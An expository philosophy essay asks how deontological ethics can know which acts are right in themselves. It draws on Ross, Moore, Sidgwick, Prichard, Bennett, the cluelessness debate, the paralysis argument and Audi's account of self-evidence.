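# How Deontological Ethics Can Know Which Actions Are Right in Themselves

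## What is the problem?

Deontological ethics is the family of moral theories according to which people ought to do some things, and ought not to do others, for reasons other than the value of the results. The name comes from the Greek word for duty. A deontologist might hold that a person should keep a promise because she made it, or that nobody may kill an innocent person even to save several others. The main rival is consequentialism, according to which the rightness of an act depends only on how good its results are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* illustrates the difference with a surgeon who has five patients dying of organ failure and one healthy patient whose organs would save them. If killing the healthy patient has no other relevant effects, a consequentialist will normally have to conclude that the surgeon is required to do it. Deontologists think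 most people are right to recoil from that conclusion.

A consequentialist can count broken promises and violated rights among the bad results. This brings consequentialism closer to deontology, but the two still disagree in some cases. Someone trying to minimize the number of broken promises in the world ought to break her own promise whenever that would stop two other people from breaking theirs. A deontologist will usually say that she should keep her promise.

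A less dramatic case shows the difficulty about knowledge. In *The Right and the Good*, Ross (1930), an Oxford philosopher and the best-known deontologist of the twentieth century, imagined a man who has promised A a service worth 1,000 units of good to A. The man then finds that he could instead do something worth 1,001 units to B, to whom he has promised nothing. The other consequences of the two acts are equal in value. Ross thought that the man should keep his promise, and that only a much larger difference in good would excuse him from it.

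Consequentialists usually reply that the other effects are never equal, because each broken promise weakens the general trust on which people rely. Ross answered by including this effect in the calculation. Let *x* be the good that keeping the promise does for trust, and *y* the harm that breaking it does. The totals are then 1,000 + *x* for keeping the promise and 1,001 − *y* for breaking it, so keeping it may well produce more good. But suppose the benefit to B is 1,000 + *x* + *y* + *z*, where *z* is positive, however small. After the harm *y* is subtracted, breaking the promise yields 1,000 + *x* + *z*, still more than keeping it does. Ross doubted that so small a surplus frees anyone from a promise. He also considered two men dying together, alone, one of whom has made the other a promise. Neither keeping nor breaking it could affect public confidence, but Ross thought the duty remained.

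Both sides in this dispute can agree on what each act will bring about and how much good it will do, and still disagree about what the man should do. They have no more facts about results to discover, so if Ross is right that the man should keep his promise, it is not obvious what could show it.

Ross thought that other considerations can outweigh a promise. A man who has promised to meet a friend for some trivial purpose should miss the appointment if he can prevent a serious accident by doing so. Even then, on Ross's account, the promise counts for something, which is why the man feels compunction and owes his friend some amends. A pro tanto duty is a consideration that always counts for or against an act but that other considerations can outweigh. Ross called this a "prima facie duty", but he apologised for the term because it suggests a first impression that may turn out to be illusory.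 McNaughton and Rawling, in *Deontology*, are among the later writers who prefer "pro tanto". A person's overall duty is what she ought to do once she has weighed every pro tanto duty in the situation. The man in the example has a pro tanto duty to keep his appointment and an overall duty to prevent the accident. Some deontologists, unlike Ross, hold that certain prohibitions are absolute, so that nothing outweighs them. Kant, for example, notoriously thought it wrong to lie even to prevent a murder.

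Empirical justification rests on observation or experiment. The claim that a drug lowers blood pressure, for example, needs trials, and unfavourable results can overturn it. A priori justification does not rely on experience, beyond whatever experience a person needs to understand the claim. A standard example is that a triangle with two equal sides has two equal angles, which can be proved without measuring any triangles. In *Utilitarianism*, written in the 1860s, Mill used this distinction to divide moral philosophers into two schools. One held that moral principles are evident a priori to anyone who understands the words, and the other that right and wrong are matters of observation and experience. Mill noticed that the two schools recognised largely the same moral rules but disagreed about the evidence for them.

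### Two kinds of question and their evidence

In *Principia Ethica* (1903), the Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore argued that moral philosophers had confused the question of what kinds of thing ought to exist for their own sake with the question of what kinds of action people ought to perform.

Moore held that there is no evidence for answers to the first question. Nobody can infer from some other truth that knowledge, say, or the enjoyment of beauty is good in itself. In the book's fifth chapter, *Ethics in Relation to Conduct*, he calls such claims self-evident, meaning that they do not rest on any other claims. He does not mean that they are true because they seem true to people. If a claim seems true to someone, that may give her a reason to believe it, but she may be mistaken.

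Moore held that answers to the second question can, in principle, be proved. The proof needs causal truths about what an action will bring about and truths of the first kind about which of those results are good. No other evidence is relevant. Whether a doctor ought to give a patient morphine, for example, would depend on the drug's effects, which are a medical matter, and on how good or bad those effects are in themselves. Moore applied this to even the gravest rules. On his view, to say that we have a duty not to murder is to say that murder will never cause as much good as avoiding it would. Even if conscience makes us completely sure of the rule, an investigation of causes and effects could still confirm or refute it.

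Moore contrasted himself with what he called the "Intuitionist proper", who denies this second half of the scheme and holds that no enquiry into results can prove or disprove that an action is right or a duty. The deontologist in the promise case takes this position. She treats "one ought to keep promises" as Moore treated "knowledge is good", as a claim that has to stand without support from anything else.

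Moore argued that a deontologist cannot do this. To call an action someone's absolute duty, he reasoned, is to say that doing it has a unique value. The action cannot be the only valuable thing in the world, or the most valuable, since there are many duties and the same would have to be true of each. So the statement can only mean that the world as a whole will be better if the person does this than if she does anything else. The first step is the weak one, because a deontologist need not grant that calling an act a duty ranks its value. Ross did not grant it. He thought that nobody means by "right" simply "productive of the best results". He observed that ordinary people who keep a promise because they think they ought to are thinking much more of the past than of the future. If Ross is right about the meaning of the word, the claim that the right act is always the one with the best results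 is substantive and needs its own support, so consequentialists may face a version of the same problem.

### The argument

The problem can be stated as an argument that uses three terms. An act is intrinsically right if it is right because of the kind of act it is, not because of its consequences. Someone has an intuition when a claim seems true to her, or she believes it, without inferring it from other claims. Revelation is knowledge that comes from a god.

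1. An intrinsically right act is right whatever follows from it.
2. So no finding about what follows from acts of a certain kind can show that they are, or are not, intrinsically right.
3. Apart from results, observation can tell us only what people do, in what circumstances and with what intentions. It cannot tell us that acts of that kind are right.
4. So no observation can show that acts of a certain kind are, or are not, intrinsically right.
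5. What no observation can show, people know by intuition or by revelation, or they do not know it.
6. So people know which acts are intrinsically right by intuition or by revelation, or they do not know it.

Rejecting step 1 outright means giving up on intrinsic rightness, as Moore did for conduct. A follower of Ross will want to amend it to say that the act is *pro tanto* right whatever follows, since on Ross's view an act's consequences can change a person's overall duty. The difficulty remains, because the claim that lying always counts against an act still seems impossible to test against evidence. If a lie would save a thousand lives, that may well show that someone ought to tell it, but it does not show that its being a lie counted for nothing.

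Step 2 is less secure than it looks, because results could be a reliable sign that an act is right even if they are not what makes it right. *Deontology for Consequentialists*, an essay posted on a web forum, includes a comparison that helps here, though it uses it for a different purpose. Suppose that all and only the animals with spines have kidneys. Anyone who finds a spine can then safely infer kidneys, though the two are different things. Good results might indicate rightness in the same way. But zoologists can establish their correlation only because they can look for kidneys separately. To establish the corresponding correlation in ethics, Ross observed, someone would have to collect a large variety of acts that she already judged to be right, and then trace their consequences into an unending future. Even if she could finish the second task, the first requires the very knowledge whose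 source is in question. Results could therefore be evidence of intrinsic rightness only for someone who had another way of recognising it, or some other guarantee of the connection, such as a belief that God commands whatever is useful.

Those who reject step 3 think that we can learn by observation which actions are right. Moral naturalists think this because they treat moral facts as part of the natural world that science studies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Epistemology* lists this as one of three accounts of what moral facts might be. The second is that they concern the will of God, which fits naturally with knowing them through revelation. The third is that they form a realm of their own, which fits naturally with knowing them through intuition.

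Sidgwick points out in *Methods of Ethics* that "inductive" and "intuitive" moralists reach different kinds of conclusion, though people often mistakenly contrast them as if they had rival methods for finding out the same thing. The inductive moralists establish from experience that certain kinds of act tend to produce pleasure, while the intuitive moralists claim to know that certain kinds of act are right. To get from pleasure to rightness, the inductive moralist needs the further principle that people ought to aim at pleasure, because experience can show at most that they do aim at it.

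Sidgwick also described a kind of induction that avoids this criticism. A moralist might start from judgements that particular acts were right or wrong and generalise from them, as a physicist generalises from observations. This is a promising reply, but its success depends on the status of those judgements. If they are themselves intuitions, the method still relies on intuition, though at a different point.

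The remaining step is step 5, and the obvious objection is that its list is too short. Kant tried to derive duties from what a rational agent can consistently will, which is neither intuition nor revelation. Other philosophers have looked to what people would agree on, or have adjusted general rules and particular judgements until they fit each other. Mill, who was writing about ultimate ends and not duties, conceded that such ends cannot be directly proved. But he thought considerations could still be "capable of determining the intellect" to accept or reject them, and that this was as good as proof.

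Some philosophers also accept the whole argument calmly. Ross did, and so did his Oxford colleague H. A. Prichard, who held that people apprehend their obligations immediately and are mistaken to ask for a proof. Sceptics accept it too, and take the last option in step 6. Philosophers who think that moral statements express attitudes, and are neither true nor false, deny that there is anything here to know.

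### Where an act stops and its results begin

The argument relies on an unclear distinction between an act and its results. A killing always involves a death, and a liar tries to make someone believe something false. If deaths and false beliefs are results, then the wrongness of killing and lying has to do with results, and the phrase "whatever follows" needs some care.

An ordinary description of what someone did already includes some of the consequences of his movements. *Whatever the Consequences* (Bennett, 1966) illustrates this with a killing. James tightens his fingers round a knife and moves his hand. The knife enters Henry's body and cuts an artery, blood escapes, Henry's cells lose their oxygen, and he dies. "James moved his hand" covers only the beginning of this sequence, while "James killed Henry" covers all of it. There can be several proper places to draw the line between an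 action and its consequences, but it cannot go just anywhere. Bennett says that a doctor who writes up his notes while a patient dies for want of an operation is not killing her as he writes.

Sidgwick had made much the same observation about truth-telling. A witness may foresee that the jury will believe his true statement, and foresee just as surely that the statement, together with the other evidence, will lead them to the wrong verdict. Common usage nonetheless counts the true belief as part of the act, which is why it is an act of veracity, and counts the mistaken verdict as a consequence. Sidgwick concluded that a moralist can disregard consequences only for classes of action where ordinary language settles well enough which events belong to the act.

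Ross used this flexibility. Suppose a man has promised to return a friend's book and does so by post. Described as packing and posting a parcel, his act has no moral importance except for what it leads to. But it can be described just as truly as securing his friend's possession of the book, and Ross argued that under this description the act fulfils a promise and is right by its own nature. He accepted an odd corollary. If the man packs the book carelessly and it arrives, he has done his duty, but if he packs it with great care and a thief takes it from the mail, he has not. Zimmerman notes in *On the Fulfillment of Moral Obligation* that Ross repudiated the view of obligation behind this corollary in his later book, *Foundations of Ethics*.

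Another difficulty with the manoeuvre is that consequentialists can use it too. If any result can become part of the act by redescription, a consequentialist can say that her one favoured kind of act, producing the most good, is right in itself. Ross himself pointed out that writing a begging letter for a hospital can also be described as producing whatever good comes of the letter, and he was content to say that producing good is intrinsically right as well. So the difference between the two families of theory must lie in the reasons they give, not simply in whether they include results in the description of the act. For the deontologist, the death makes the act a killing, and its being a killing counts against it even where the total outcome would be better than that of any alternative. In step 2 of the argument, "what follows" must likewise mean whatever lies beyond the events that the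 description of the act includes, together with the value of the outcome as a whole.

Bennett's own aim was more hostile. He considered a case in which a woman in labour will die unless the surgeon crushes the head of her unborn child, but if he does not operate, he can deliver the child alive after her death. Those who hold that it is always wrong to kill an innocent human, whatever the consequences, forbid the operation, because operating would be killing the child, while the woman's death would only be a consequence of not operating. Bennett agreed that this is the correct way to distinguish an act from its consequences. But how far the surgeon expects the death, how inevitable it is and whether he is aiming at it, which plainly matter morally, are the same whether he operates or not. The remaining differences are that the child's death would follow more immediately on what the surgeon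 does with his hands, and that the woman's would come about through his refraining. Bennett could not see how either difference could matter morally.

He granted that no one can disprove the absolute rule, but concluded that anyone who accepts it has either failed to see what it involves or is simply obeying an authority. This comes close to saying that such a rule could come only from revelation. Many deontologists would reply that the difference between doing harm and allowing it does matter in itself, and here the two sides seem to be reporting opposite intuitions. His attack applies much less to promises, because A differs from B in Ross's case in that the man gave A his word, and that remains true wherever anyone draws the line between his act and its effects.

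### Knowing a rule and knowing that an act falls under it

Deontologists need plenty of observation to judge an act. *Deontology for Consequentialists* distinguishes deontology from consequentialism by time: a deontologist judges an act by facts about what came before it or was true during it, such as a past promise, the agent's intention or the rights of the people affected. Most of these are ordinary facts that a witness could report. To know that he ought to post this book to this friend, a man must remember what he promised and check that he has the right book. If he has confused it with another, he can discover the mistake from evidence.

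All of this shows only that the rule that one ought to keep promises applies, and is not evidence for the rule itself. Mill thought that both of his schools accepted this distinction, since both held that we judge an individual action by applying a law to it, not by simply perceiving its morality. In the obstetric example, the surgeon knows from medicine that operating will kill the child, but no medical finding is evidence for or against the separate premise that killing an innocent human is always wrong. The numbered argument concerns moral premises like this one.

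On a theory like Ross's, a person may know the rules and which of them apply but still not know her overall duty, because several pro tanto duties can conflict. Results also matter, since Ross's list of duties includes doing good and avoiding harm as well as keeping promises. He thought that nearly every act eventually harms someone and that no general principle settles how much each consideration weighs, so a judgement about what to do in a particular situation is never more than probable opinion. He thought only the general principles were certain, such as the principle that a promise as such counts in favour of keeping it.

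## Does consequentialism have the evidence that deontology lacks?

Consequentialism seems to avoid this difficulty, because observation can tell people what an act brings about. An example shows how far observation takes them. A woman has promised to pay for her cousin's holiday. She then learns that the same money, spent on mosquito nets, would save a child from malaria. A consequentialist might reason like this:

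1. If she buys the nets, a child who would have died will live. If she pays for the holiday, her cousin will enjoy it. The other effects of the two acts are equally good.
2. It is better that the child should live than that the cousin should have a holiday.
3. So buying the nets has the better results.
4. People ought always to do whatever has the best results.
5. So she ought to buy the nets.

Observation bears on step 1, because doctors can compare how many children die with and without nets, but it does not bear on step 2 in the same way. Someone who thought the holiday mattered more than the child's life would be badly mistaken, but she might predict every event correctly, and counting more deaths would not correct her mistake. Moore held that there is no evidence for claims like step 2. Ross needs such claims too, for his duty to do good.

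Step 4 is the distinctively consequentialist premise. Ross could well agree that the woman should buy the nets, because a life is worth much more than a holiday, and still reject step 4. If someone tested step 4 by comparing a society whose members follow it with one whose members simply keep their promises, and found the first society happier, this would support step 4 only for people who already believed that happiness settles what anyone ought to do. If the second society were happier, consequentialists would keep step 4 and recommend the habit of keeping promises because it has better results.

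So the deontologist can reply that consequentialists also rely on moral premises that no observation supports. This reply doesn't show that promises bind anyone, and a sceptic can accept it and reject both theories. But it does mean that deontology's reliance on such premises is no reason to prefer consequentialism.

### Sidgwick's axioms

A consequentialist may grant this and say that her premises are more evident than the deontologist's. Sidgwick, a Cambridge philosopher a generation after Mill, took this view. He defended utilitarianism, the form of consequentialism that judges results by the happiness of everyone affected. He looked for moral principles as evident as the axiom that equals added to equals make equal wholes, and found them in justice, prudence and benevolence.

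Sidgwick's axiom of justice is that if it would be wrong for B to treat A in some way, it cannot be right for A to treat B that way merely because they are two different people. Their natures or circumstances must differ. His axiom of prudence is that a person should care about her future as much as her present. She may discount a future good because it is uncertain, but not just because it is later.

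Sidgwick deduced benevolence from two further intuitions. The first is that, from the point of view of the universe, no individual's good matters more than anyone else's. The second is that a rational being is bound to aim at good generally, not merely at one part of it. He concluded that each person must regard anyone else's good as much as her own, unless it is smaller or she is less able to know or secure it. He did not find "I ought to keep my promises" self-evident, and thought it needed a justification even if it was true.

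Sidgwick came to this position reluctantly. As an undergraduate he had to read an intuitionist textbook, which left him thinking that intuitionmoralists were hopelessly loose in their definitions and axioms. He became a follower of Mill, but he could not find in Mill a reason to sacrifice his own happiness to the general happiness. He did not find one in Kant's principle that whatever is right for one person is right for anyone in similar circumstances either, because an egoist can accept that principle by agreeing that everyone should put themselves first. Sidgwick concluded that the rule of aiming at the general happiness "must rest on a fundamental moral intuition" if it was to bind him at all. He described himself as "a Utilitarian again, but on an Intuitional basis". He also thought that only an axiom like benevolence could fill a gap in Mill's attempted proof of utilitarianism, and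 that a separate argument was needed to show that the good to be promoted is happiness.

These axioms probably do not favour consequentialism. Deontologists can accept justice and prudence as they stand. They can also accept benevolence as a pro tanto duty, because the axiom does not imply that nothing else counts. One of Sidgwick's formulations forbids a person to put his own smaller good before someone else's larger one. That formulation does not apply to Ross's promise case, because neither A's good nor B's is the promiser's own.

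Sidgwick reached "nothing else counts" by elimination. He went through the rules of common-sense morality and found no self-evident principle among them that conflicted with utilitarianism. But he was asking whether those rules hold without qualification. Ross makes the weaker claim that a promise always counts for something, and exceptions that refute an absolute rule may not refute that claim. Sidgwick also admitted that preferring one's own happiness seemed to him as undeniably reasonable as preferring the greater good. He could not reconcile the two without assuming that the universe is under moral government.

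### Can anyone know the results?

Step 1 of the argument about the nets included the assumption that the two acts' other effects are equally good. In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), James Lenman argued that we cannot make such judgments, because we can foresee only a tiny part of an act's effects.

In *Cluelessness* (2016), Greaves explains why with the example of stopping to help an old lady across the road. Stopping slightly changes when both people reach each later point on their way home, which delays or speeds up other people by a few seconds. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a few seconds are enough to change which sperm fertilises the egg. A different child is then born, and everything that child does, with all its consequences over the following centuries, is partly an effect of helping the old lady. The difference between what the two possible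 children would do in their lives almost certainly matters more than one safe crossing.

MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"*, a handout for an ethics course, sets out the argument that if the right act is the one with the best actual consequences, we can hardly ever tell whether we or others are acting rightly. Hitler's starting the Holocaust greatly changed which people later existed, so on this view it is almost impossible to tell whether he acted wrongly. Since we can tell that he did, the argument goes, consequentialism is false. This last step relies on a case verdict, a judgement that a particular act was wrong, which nobody reached by adding up the act's effects over all time. A consequentialist who distrusts such verdicts may not be persuaded, but she still has to explain how she knows what to do.

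Moore suggested that the effects of an act probably fade with time, and later writers compared them to ripples on a pond. Greaves replies that the number of people whose identity an act affects is likely to grow from one generation to the next. The good and bad effects will not simply cancel out either. If an act has *n* independent effects, each equally likely to add or subtract one unit of value, the average size of the total, ignoring its sign, grows in proportion to the square root of *n*. With 10,000 effects it is about 80 units, far more than a foreseeable benefit of one unit. Greaves therefore accepts that nobody can be much more than 50% confident that either of two acts will actually have the better consequences.

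She does not think this matters in cases like the old lady's, because people can go by expected value instead. The expected value of an act is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Let *b* be the benefit of helping the old lady, *D* the harm that some future dictator would do, *p* the probability that the dictator will exist only if she gets help, and *q* the probability that he will exist only if she does not. The expected value of helping then exceeds that of not helping by *b* − *pD* + *qD*. For every story in which helping leads to the dictator, there is an equally plausible story in which not helping does, so *p* equals *q* and the difference is just *b*, however large *D* is.

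Lenman objected that this reasoning depends on a principle of indifference, on which we should give equal probabilities to possibilities when we have no more reason to believe one than another. Without restrictions, the principle leads to contradictions. If all I know about a book is that its cover is a single colour, the principle seems to give a probability of one half that it is red, since it is either red or not. But if I list *n* possible colours, the probability becomes 1/*n*. Greaves answers that some restricted version must be true, even if nobody can yet state it. Statistical reasoning in medicine, for example, usually starts from an assumption of this sort, and a person who refused to make it would have no grounds for following her doctor's advice. Greaves takes it to be intuitively clear that the reasoning is sound in the old lady's case. This is plausible, but it means that the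 consequentialist relies on an intuition, about probability rather than morality, even in working out what to expect.

Greaves calls cases like this "simple". In a "complex" case, we have some reason to think that the unforeseen effects of one act will be systematically better, some reason to think that they will be worse, and no clear way to weigh these reasons. Her main example is mosquito nets. Charity evaluators typically count the young children whom the nets save from malaria. But saving children also affects the size of the population, because the survivors will have children and because birth rates respond to child mortality. These effects may well be larger than the benefit to the children saved, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. The arguments on the two sides are not symmetrical, so we have no basis for treating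 good and bad effects as equally likely and assuming that they cancel out.

We can represent this state of mind with a set of probability assignments, all of them reasonable. Suppose the nets are 10 units better than the alternative on one assignment and 5 units worse on another. A permissive rule allows any act unless some alternative beats it on every assignment, so here it allows both acts. A strict rule forbids any act that some alternative beats on even one assignment, so here it forbids both. Greaves tentatively prefers a third option, on which it is indeterminate whether either act is permissible. She also points out that choosing a career or going to war has the same structure, yet people do not usually find such choices paralysing. She leaves open whether the worry about charity is any deeper.

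*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases breaks down and that the problem is worse than Greaves thinks. Joanna Burch-Brown is more optimistic. In *Clues for Consequentialists* (2014), she argues on statistical grounds that certain patterns of action tend to have better consequences, so we have good reason to recommend them even though we cannot trace each act's effects. Observation can then provide some evidence about which actions are right, although the results anyone has recorded span only a small part of the period that consequentialists care about.

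Consequentialists can also reply without claiming that we know the results. Dorsey (2012), in *Consequentialism, metaphysical realism and the argument from cluelessness*, argues that cluelessness should trouble consequentialists no more than scepticism about knowledge troubles people who believe in a mind-independent world. *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, a forum post that shares Lenman's title, likewise holds that we should settle what matters before asking whether we can keep track of it. This seems right as a defence of the theory's truth, since a principle can be true even if we are bad at applying it. But a consequentialist who relies on this defence can no longer claim that her theory is better because its verdicts are open to evidence.

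### The paralysis argument

Greaves notes that any plausible moral theory gives some weight to results, so deontologists face cluelessness too. In *The Paralysis Argument*, MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) argue that deontologists are in a worse position than consequentialists. Deontologists usually hold that the reasons against doing harm are stronger than the reasons against allowing similar harm or for providing similar benefits. This is meant to explain why a driver hurrying to save five people from drowning must not run over someone who is blocking the only road.

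MacAskill and Mogensen imagine a box containing a pair of magic dice. If you shake the box, you get a dollar. A total below the average will save someone's life, and any other total will kill someone. They think a deontologist must say you ought not to shake the box, because neither the dollar nor the chance of saving a life makes up for the chance of killing. But driving to the supermarket is much the same, because it alters the traffic and so is liable to change who is born, causing some fatal accidents and preventing others over the centuries.

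Using expected value does not solve the deontologist's problem here. Suppose she gives a death she causes *k* times the weight of a life she saves, where *k* is greater than 1. Her trip has *n* possible distant effects, each with a probability *p* of being a death and the same probability of being a life saved. Together they add *np* − *knp*, or −(*k* − 1)*np*, to the case for going. For a consequentialist *k* is 1, so the sum is zero, as it was for the old lady. For the deontologist it is negative, and as *n* grows it will outweigh the benefit of getting groceries, or any other good she can foresee. If she stays at home, some people will still die and others will still escape death, but she will only have allowed these outcomes, and on MacAskill and Mogensen's assumptions they balance, so she ought to do as little as possible.

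She could restore the balance by saying that lives she saves herself also count *k* times as much as lives she allows others to save. MacAskill and Mogensen reject this with another case. You have the only vial of a drug and can either give it to one patient or let somebody else use it to save five patients you cannot reach. Clearly you should let the other person save the five. If saving people yourself had the same extra weight as killing them, you would have to save the one.

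The conclusion that we should sit still all our lives is absurd, so MacAskill and Mogensen take the argument to count against the usual deontological principles. Deontologists have several replies.

Lenman himself held that effects which even an ideally conscientious person could not foresee are not ordinarily of moral concern. But it is hard to say what makes an effect unforeseeable. If an effect counts as unforeseeable whenever its probability falls below some fixed threshold, a person could ignore a risk just below the threshold whether the risk was of killing one person or a million. MacAskill and Mogensen think, surely correctly, that the number of people at risk matters.

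Another reply is that the shopper does not do the harm herself, because other people's later free choices come between her and the accidents. But an arms dealer who sells weapons to a murderous dictator also harms people only through someone else's choices, and it seems wrong for him to make the sale even if a competitor would otherwise make it.

A more promising reply is that nobody can complain about the trip to the supermarket, because it was no more likely to harm any given person than to benefit them. *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences* (2023) develops this view. If an act does not raise anyone's risk of harm, as judged beforehand, the reason against doing harm is no stronger than the reason against allowing it. In the algebra above, this sets *k* back to 1 for distant effects and leaves it high for stabbing someone. But MacAskill and Mogensen describe a town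 considering an ambulance programmed to run over a pedestrian whenever this is necessary to save a greater number of patients on board. If everyone in the town is equally likely to be a pedestrian or a patient, the ambulance makes everyone safer, yet many deontologists would object to it. If they adopt this view, they may have to accept the ambulance or find something else wrong with it.

Deontologists can also deny that a person avoids doing harm by sitting still. If an earthquake throws you on top of someone and you lie there until she suffocates, you have killed her. Bennett proposed in later work that when an outcome depends specifically on your remaining motionless, you make it happen. On this account, a lifetime of stillness would produce its own particular future, with its own accidents, so there may be no reason to prefer it. MacAskill and Mogensen answer that the future as a whole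 may depend on your stillness even if not every accident in it does. They also find Bennett's account implausible in other cases. If Henry lies daydreaming while dust settles and completes a circuit, and the resulting explosion kills Bill, it sounds wrong to say that Henry killed him. They admit they do not know exactly what makes the earthquake case different, so this part of their argument is less secure than the rest.

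Their preferred way out is to act for the sake of the very long-term future, for example by working to prevent human extinction. The good a person aims at may then be large enough to weigh against the distant harms. But almost everything she did would have to serve this purpose, which few deontologists will welcome, and she would again need to predict results.

The argument uses facts about traffic and conception against a deontological principle, but these facts do not refute the principle by themselves. They show that the principle, combined with certain other assumptions, forbids a trip to the shops. To conclude that the principle is false, we must also judge that the trip is permissible, which is another verdict about a case.

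### What observation can settle

Two consequentialists who agree about what is good, but disagree about whether to distribute mosquito nets, can study what happens to birth rates when fewer children die. The answer might change their minds about what to do, and in principle evidence like this could change any of their practical conclusions. Two followers of Ross who disagree about how much a promise to a dying man weighs have no similar study to carry out. They need to know what he was promised and how keeping the promise would affect other people, but they may still disagree once they know this. This difference between the theories is smaller for duties not to harm, which depend on facts about results, than for duties to keep promises.

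Facts about results don't help decide between the theories themselves, as Ross's case of the 1,001 units showed. Both the consequentialist's belief that only results count and the deontologist's belief that a promise also counts need support other than facts about results.

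## Can a duty be self-evident?

Many deontologists hold that some moral claims need no support from anything else. Prichard (1912) gave an uncompromising version of this answer in *Does Moral Philosophy Rest on a Mistake?* He thought that people turn to moral philosophy when they notice how much their duties require them to give up and want a proof that they really have these duties. He argued that no such proof is possible and that it is a mistake to look for one.

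Prichard argued for this by examining the proofs that philosophers had offered. Some tried to show that doing our duty makes us happier. Such a proof, if it succeeded, would make us want to keep our engagements but would not show that we ought to. Others appealed to good results. Prichard asked his readers whether they think they ought to pay a debt because the money will make the creditor more comfortable, and he expected an immediate no. Still others said that the dutiful act is good in itself. He replied that when we call an act good, we are approving of its motive. If the motive is a sense of duty, we must recognise the duty before the goodness. If the motive is a kind desire, its goodness cannot make anyone feel obliged, because acting purely from desire is not acting from obligation. This survey leaves out attempts to derive duties from reason or from agreement, so it does not rule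 out every proof.

On Prichard's account, a person may need two kinds of ordinary information before she can recognise an obligation. One is what the act will bring about. She may see nothing wrong with telling a story until she realises that it will hurt the feelings of someone in the audience. The other is her relationship to the people affected. She may see no obligation to give X a present until she remembers that X once did her a kindness. Once she knows that the present would repay a kindness, she recognises immediately, without inference, that she ought to give it. Prichard compared this with recognising that a three-sided figure must have three angles.

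The account also explains why duties often seem to need a proof. If someone describes the act only as giving X a present, it is reasonable to ask why she should do it, and the answer is that X helped her. Prichard thought philosophers were wrong to then demand a reason for the complete act, which is repaying X's kindness. Someone who doubts that she ought to repay kindnesses should put herself in such a situation, or imagine it vividly, and think again, just as someone who doubts that 7 × 4 = 28 should do the sum again. A general test for telling knowledge from mere belief would not help her. If she could not know anything until she knew that she knew it, she would also have to know that she knew that, and so on without end.

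Obligations can conflict. Prichard dealt with this only in a footnote, where he wrote that obligations have degrees and that we must ask which is greater. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Harold Arthur Prichard*, he held early in his career that if an act is right, every act of the same type is right. He later realised this was incautious and said instead that every act of that type makes a claim on the agent, though a greater claim may defeat it.

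### Ross's list

Ross made this weaker idea the centre of his theory. Ross (1930), in *What Makes Right Acts Right?*, the second chapter of *The Right and the Good*, claimed self-evidence only for pro tanto duties. He listed seven kinds, without insisting that the list was complete:

- fidelity, which rests on a person's promises, including the implied promise not to lie that she makes by entering into conversation;
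- reparation, which rests on wrongs she has done;
- gratitude, which rests on services that others have done for her;
- justice, which requires her to prevent or upset a distribution of happiness that does not match what people deserve;
- beneficence, which rests on the fact that she can make other people better off;
- self-improvement, which rests on the fact that she can increase her own virtue or intelligence;
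- non-maleficence, the duty not to injure others, which Ross thought more binding than beneficence.

For each kind of duty, Ross claimed that an act is right so far as it has the relevant feature, such as keeping a promise. He thought that this is evident "without any need of proof, or of evidence beyond itself", though only to people who are mature enough and have given it enough attention. He compared coming to see this to learning arithmetic. A child finds that two matches and two more make four, and that the same is true of balls on a wire. By reflecting on such discoveries, she comes to see that two and two must make four. Similarly, a person first sees that keeping one particular promise is pro tanto right, then that keeping another is, and eventually that being pro tanto right belongs to the nature of keeping a promise.

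The comparison is weakest at its first step. The child can count the matches without yet seeing why there must be four, but nobody can find out by anything like counting that keeping a particular promise is pro tanto right. A person has to see this by the same kind of insight that she will later need for the general principle, so the particular promises do not give her an independent check on the principle.

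Ross did not think that anyone has this insight into overall duty. Just as a triangle with two equal sides has two equal angles, keeping a promise is pro tanto right, whatever else is true of the act. But he thought that judging an act as a whole is more like judging how beautiful a poem is, which nobody works out from a list of its merits and defects. The woman who promised her cousin a holiday could therefore find it self-evident that her promise counts and that saving a child from malaria counts, but not that saving the child matters more.

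### What "self-evident" means

Later intuitionists have tried to state Ross's claim more exactly. Bedke's *Intuitionism in Ethics* gives Robert Audi's definition, which has become standard. A self-evident claim is a truth that a person is justified in believing if she adequately understands it, and that she knows if she believes it on the basis of that understanding.

A self-evident claim does not have to be obvious. One of Audi's examples is that a grandmother can give birth to her own grandchild, which most people have to think about before they see how it could happen. Some obvious claims are also not self-evident. It is obvious that encouraging children to smoke is wrong, but someone who had never heard what smoking does to people could understand this claim perfectly and have no justification for believing it.

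A person can understand a self-evident claim without believing it. On Audi's account, adequate understanding justifies belief but does not compel it, which Stratton-Lake, in *Intuition, Self-Evidence, and Understanding*, regards as an advance on earlier accounts. A person can also know a self-evident claim without knowing that it is self-evident, since she may never have encountered the idea of self-evidence. And she can be mistaken about which claims are self-evident. Self-evident claims are true by definition, but a claim she sincerely takes to be self-evident may be false, and further thought may give her good reason to abandon it.

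Audi also disagrees with Ross's remark that the principles of duty cannot be proved. *On Audi's Marriage of Ross and Kant* explains Audi's view that a claim that needs no proof may still follow from other self-evident claims, and that deriving it from them can increase its justification. He thinks Ross's duties can be grounded in Kant's principle that we must treat people as ends and never merely as means. Someone who found both the principle and the duties self-evident would then have two reasons to believe in the duties.

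This modest definition makes intuitionism easier to defend, but it also makes it harder to show that any particular claim is self-evident. Kappel (2002) argues that Audi's notion commits him to so little that it is hard to establish that more than a few propositions, or even any, are self-evident. If people can adequately understand a self-evident claim and still not believe it, we cannot rule a claim out just because thoughtful people reject it. Understanding a claim and being convinced by it is also not enough to show that it is self-evident.

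Understanding a claim also may not be what justifies believing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Priorism in Moral Epistemology* describes someone who believes a mathematical claim because her teacher told her it was true. She thinks about it, perhaps tries some examples, and suddenly sees for herself that it is true. She seems to have understood the claim all along, so her new justification apparently comes from the experience of seeing its truth. Audi could reply that she did not understand it adequately until then, but he would have to explain adequate understanding without simply defining it as whatever produces this experience.

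According to a principle from the philosopher Michael Huemer, as Bedke sets it out, someone who believes a claim because it seems true to her has some justification for believing it, though other evidence can defeat this justification. A stick half in water looks bent, and this is a reason to think it is bent until one learns that water refracts light. A claim can still seem true to someone who has stopped believing it. Many consequentialists probably still have the intuition that a surgeon must not kill one patient to save five, even though their theory has persuaded them that he should.

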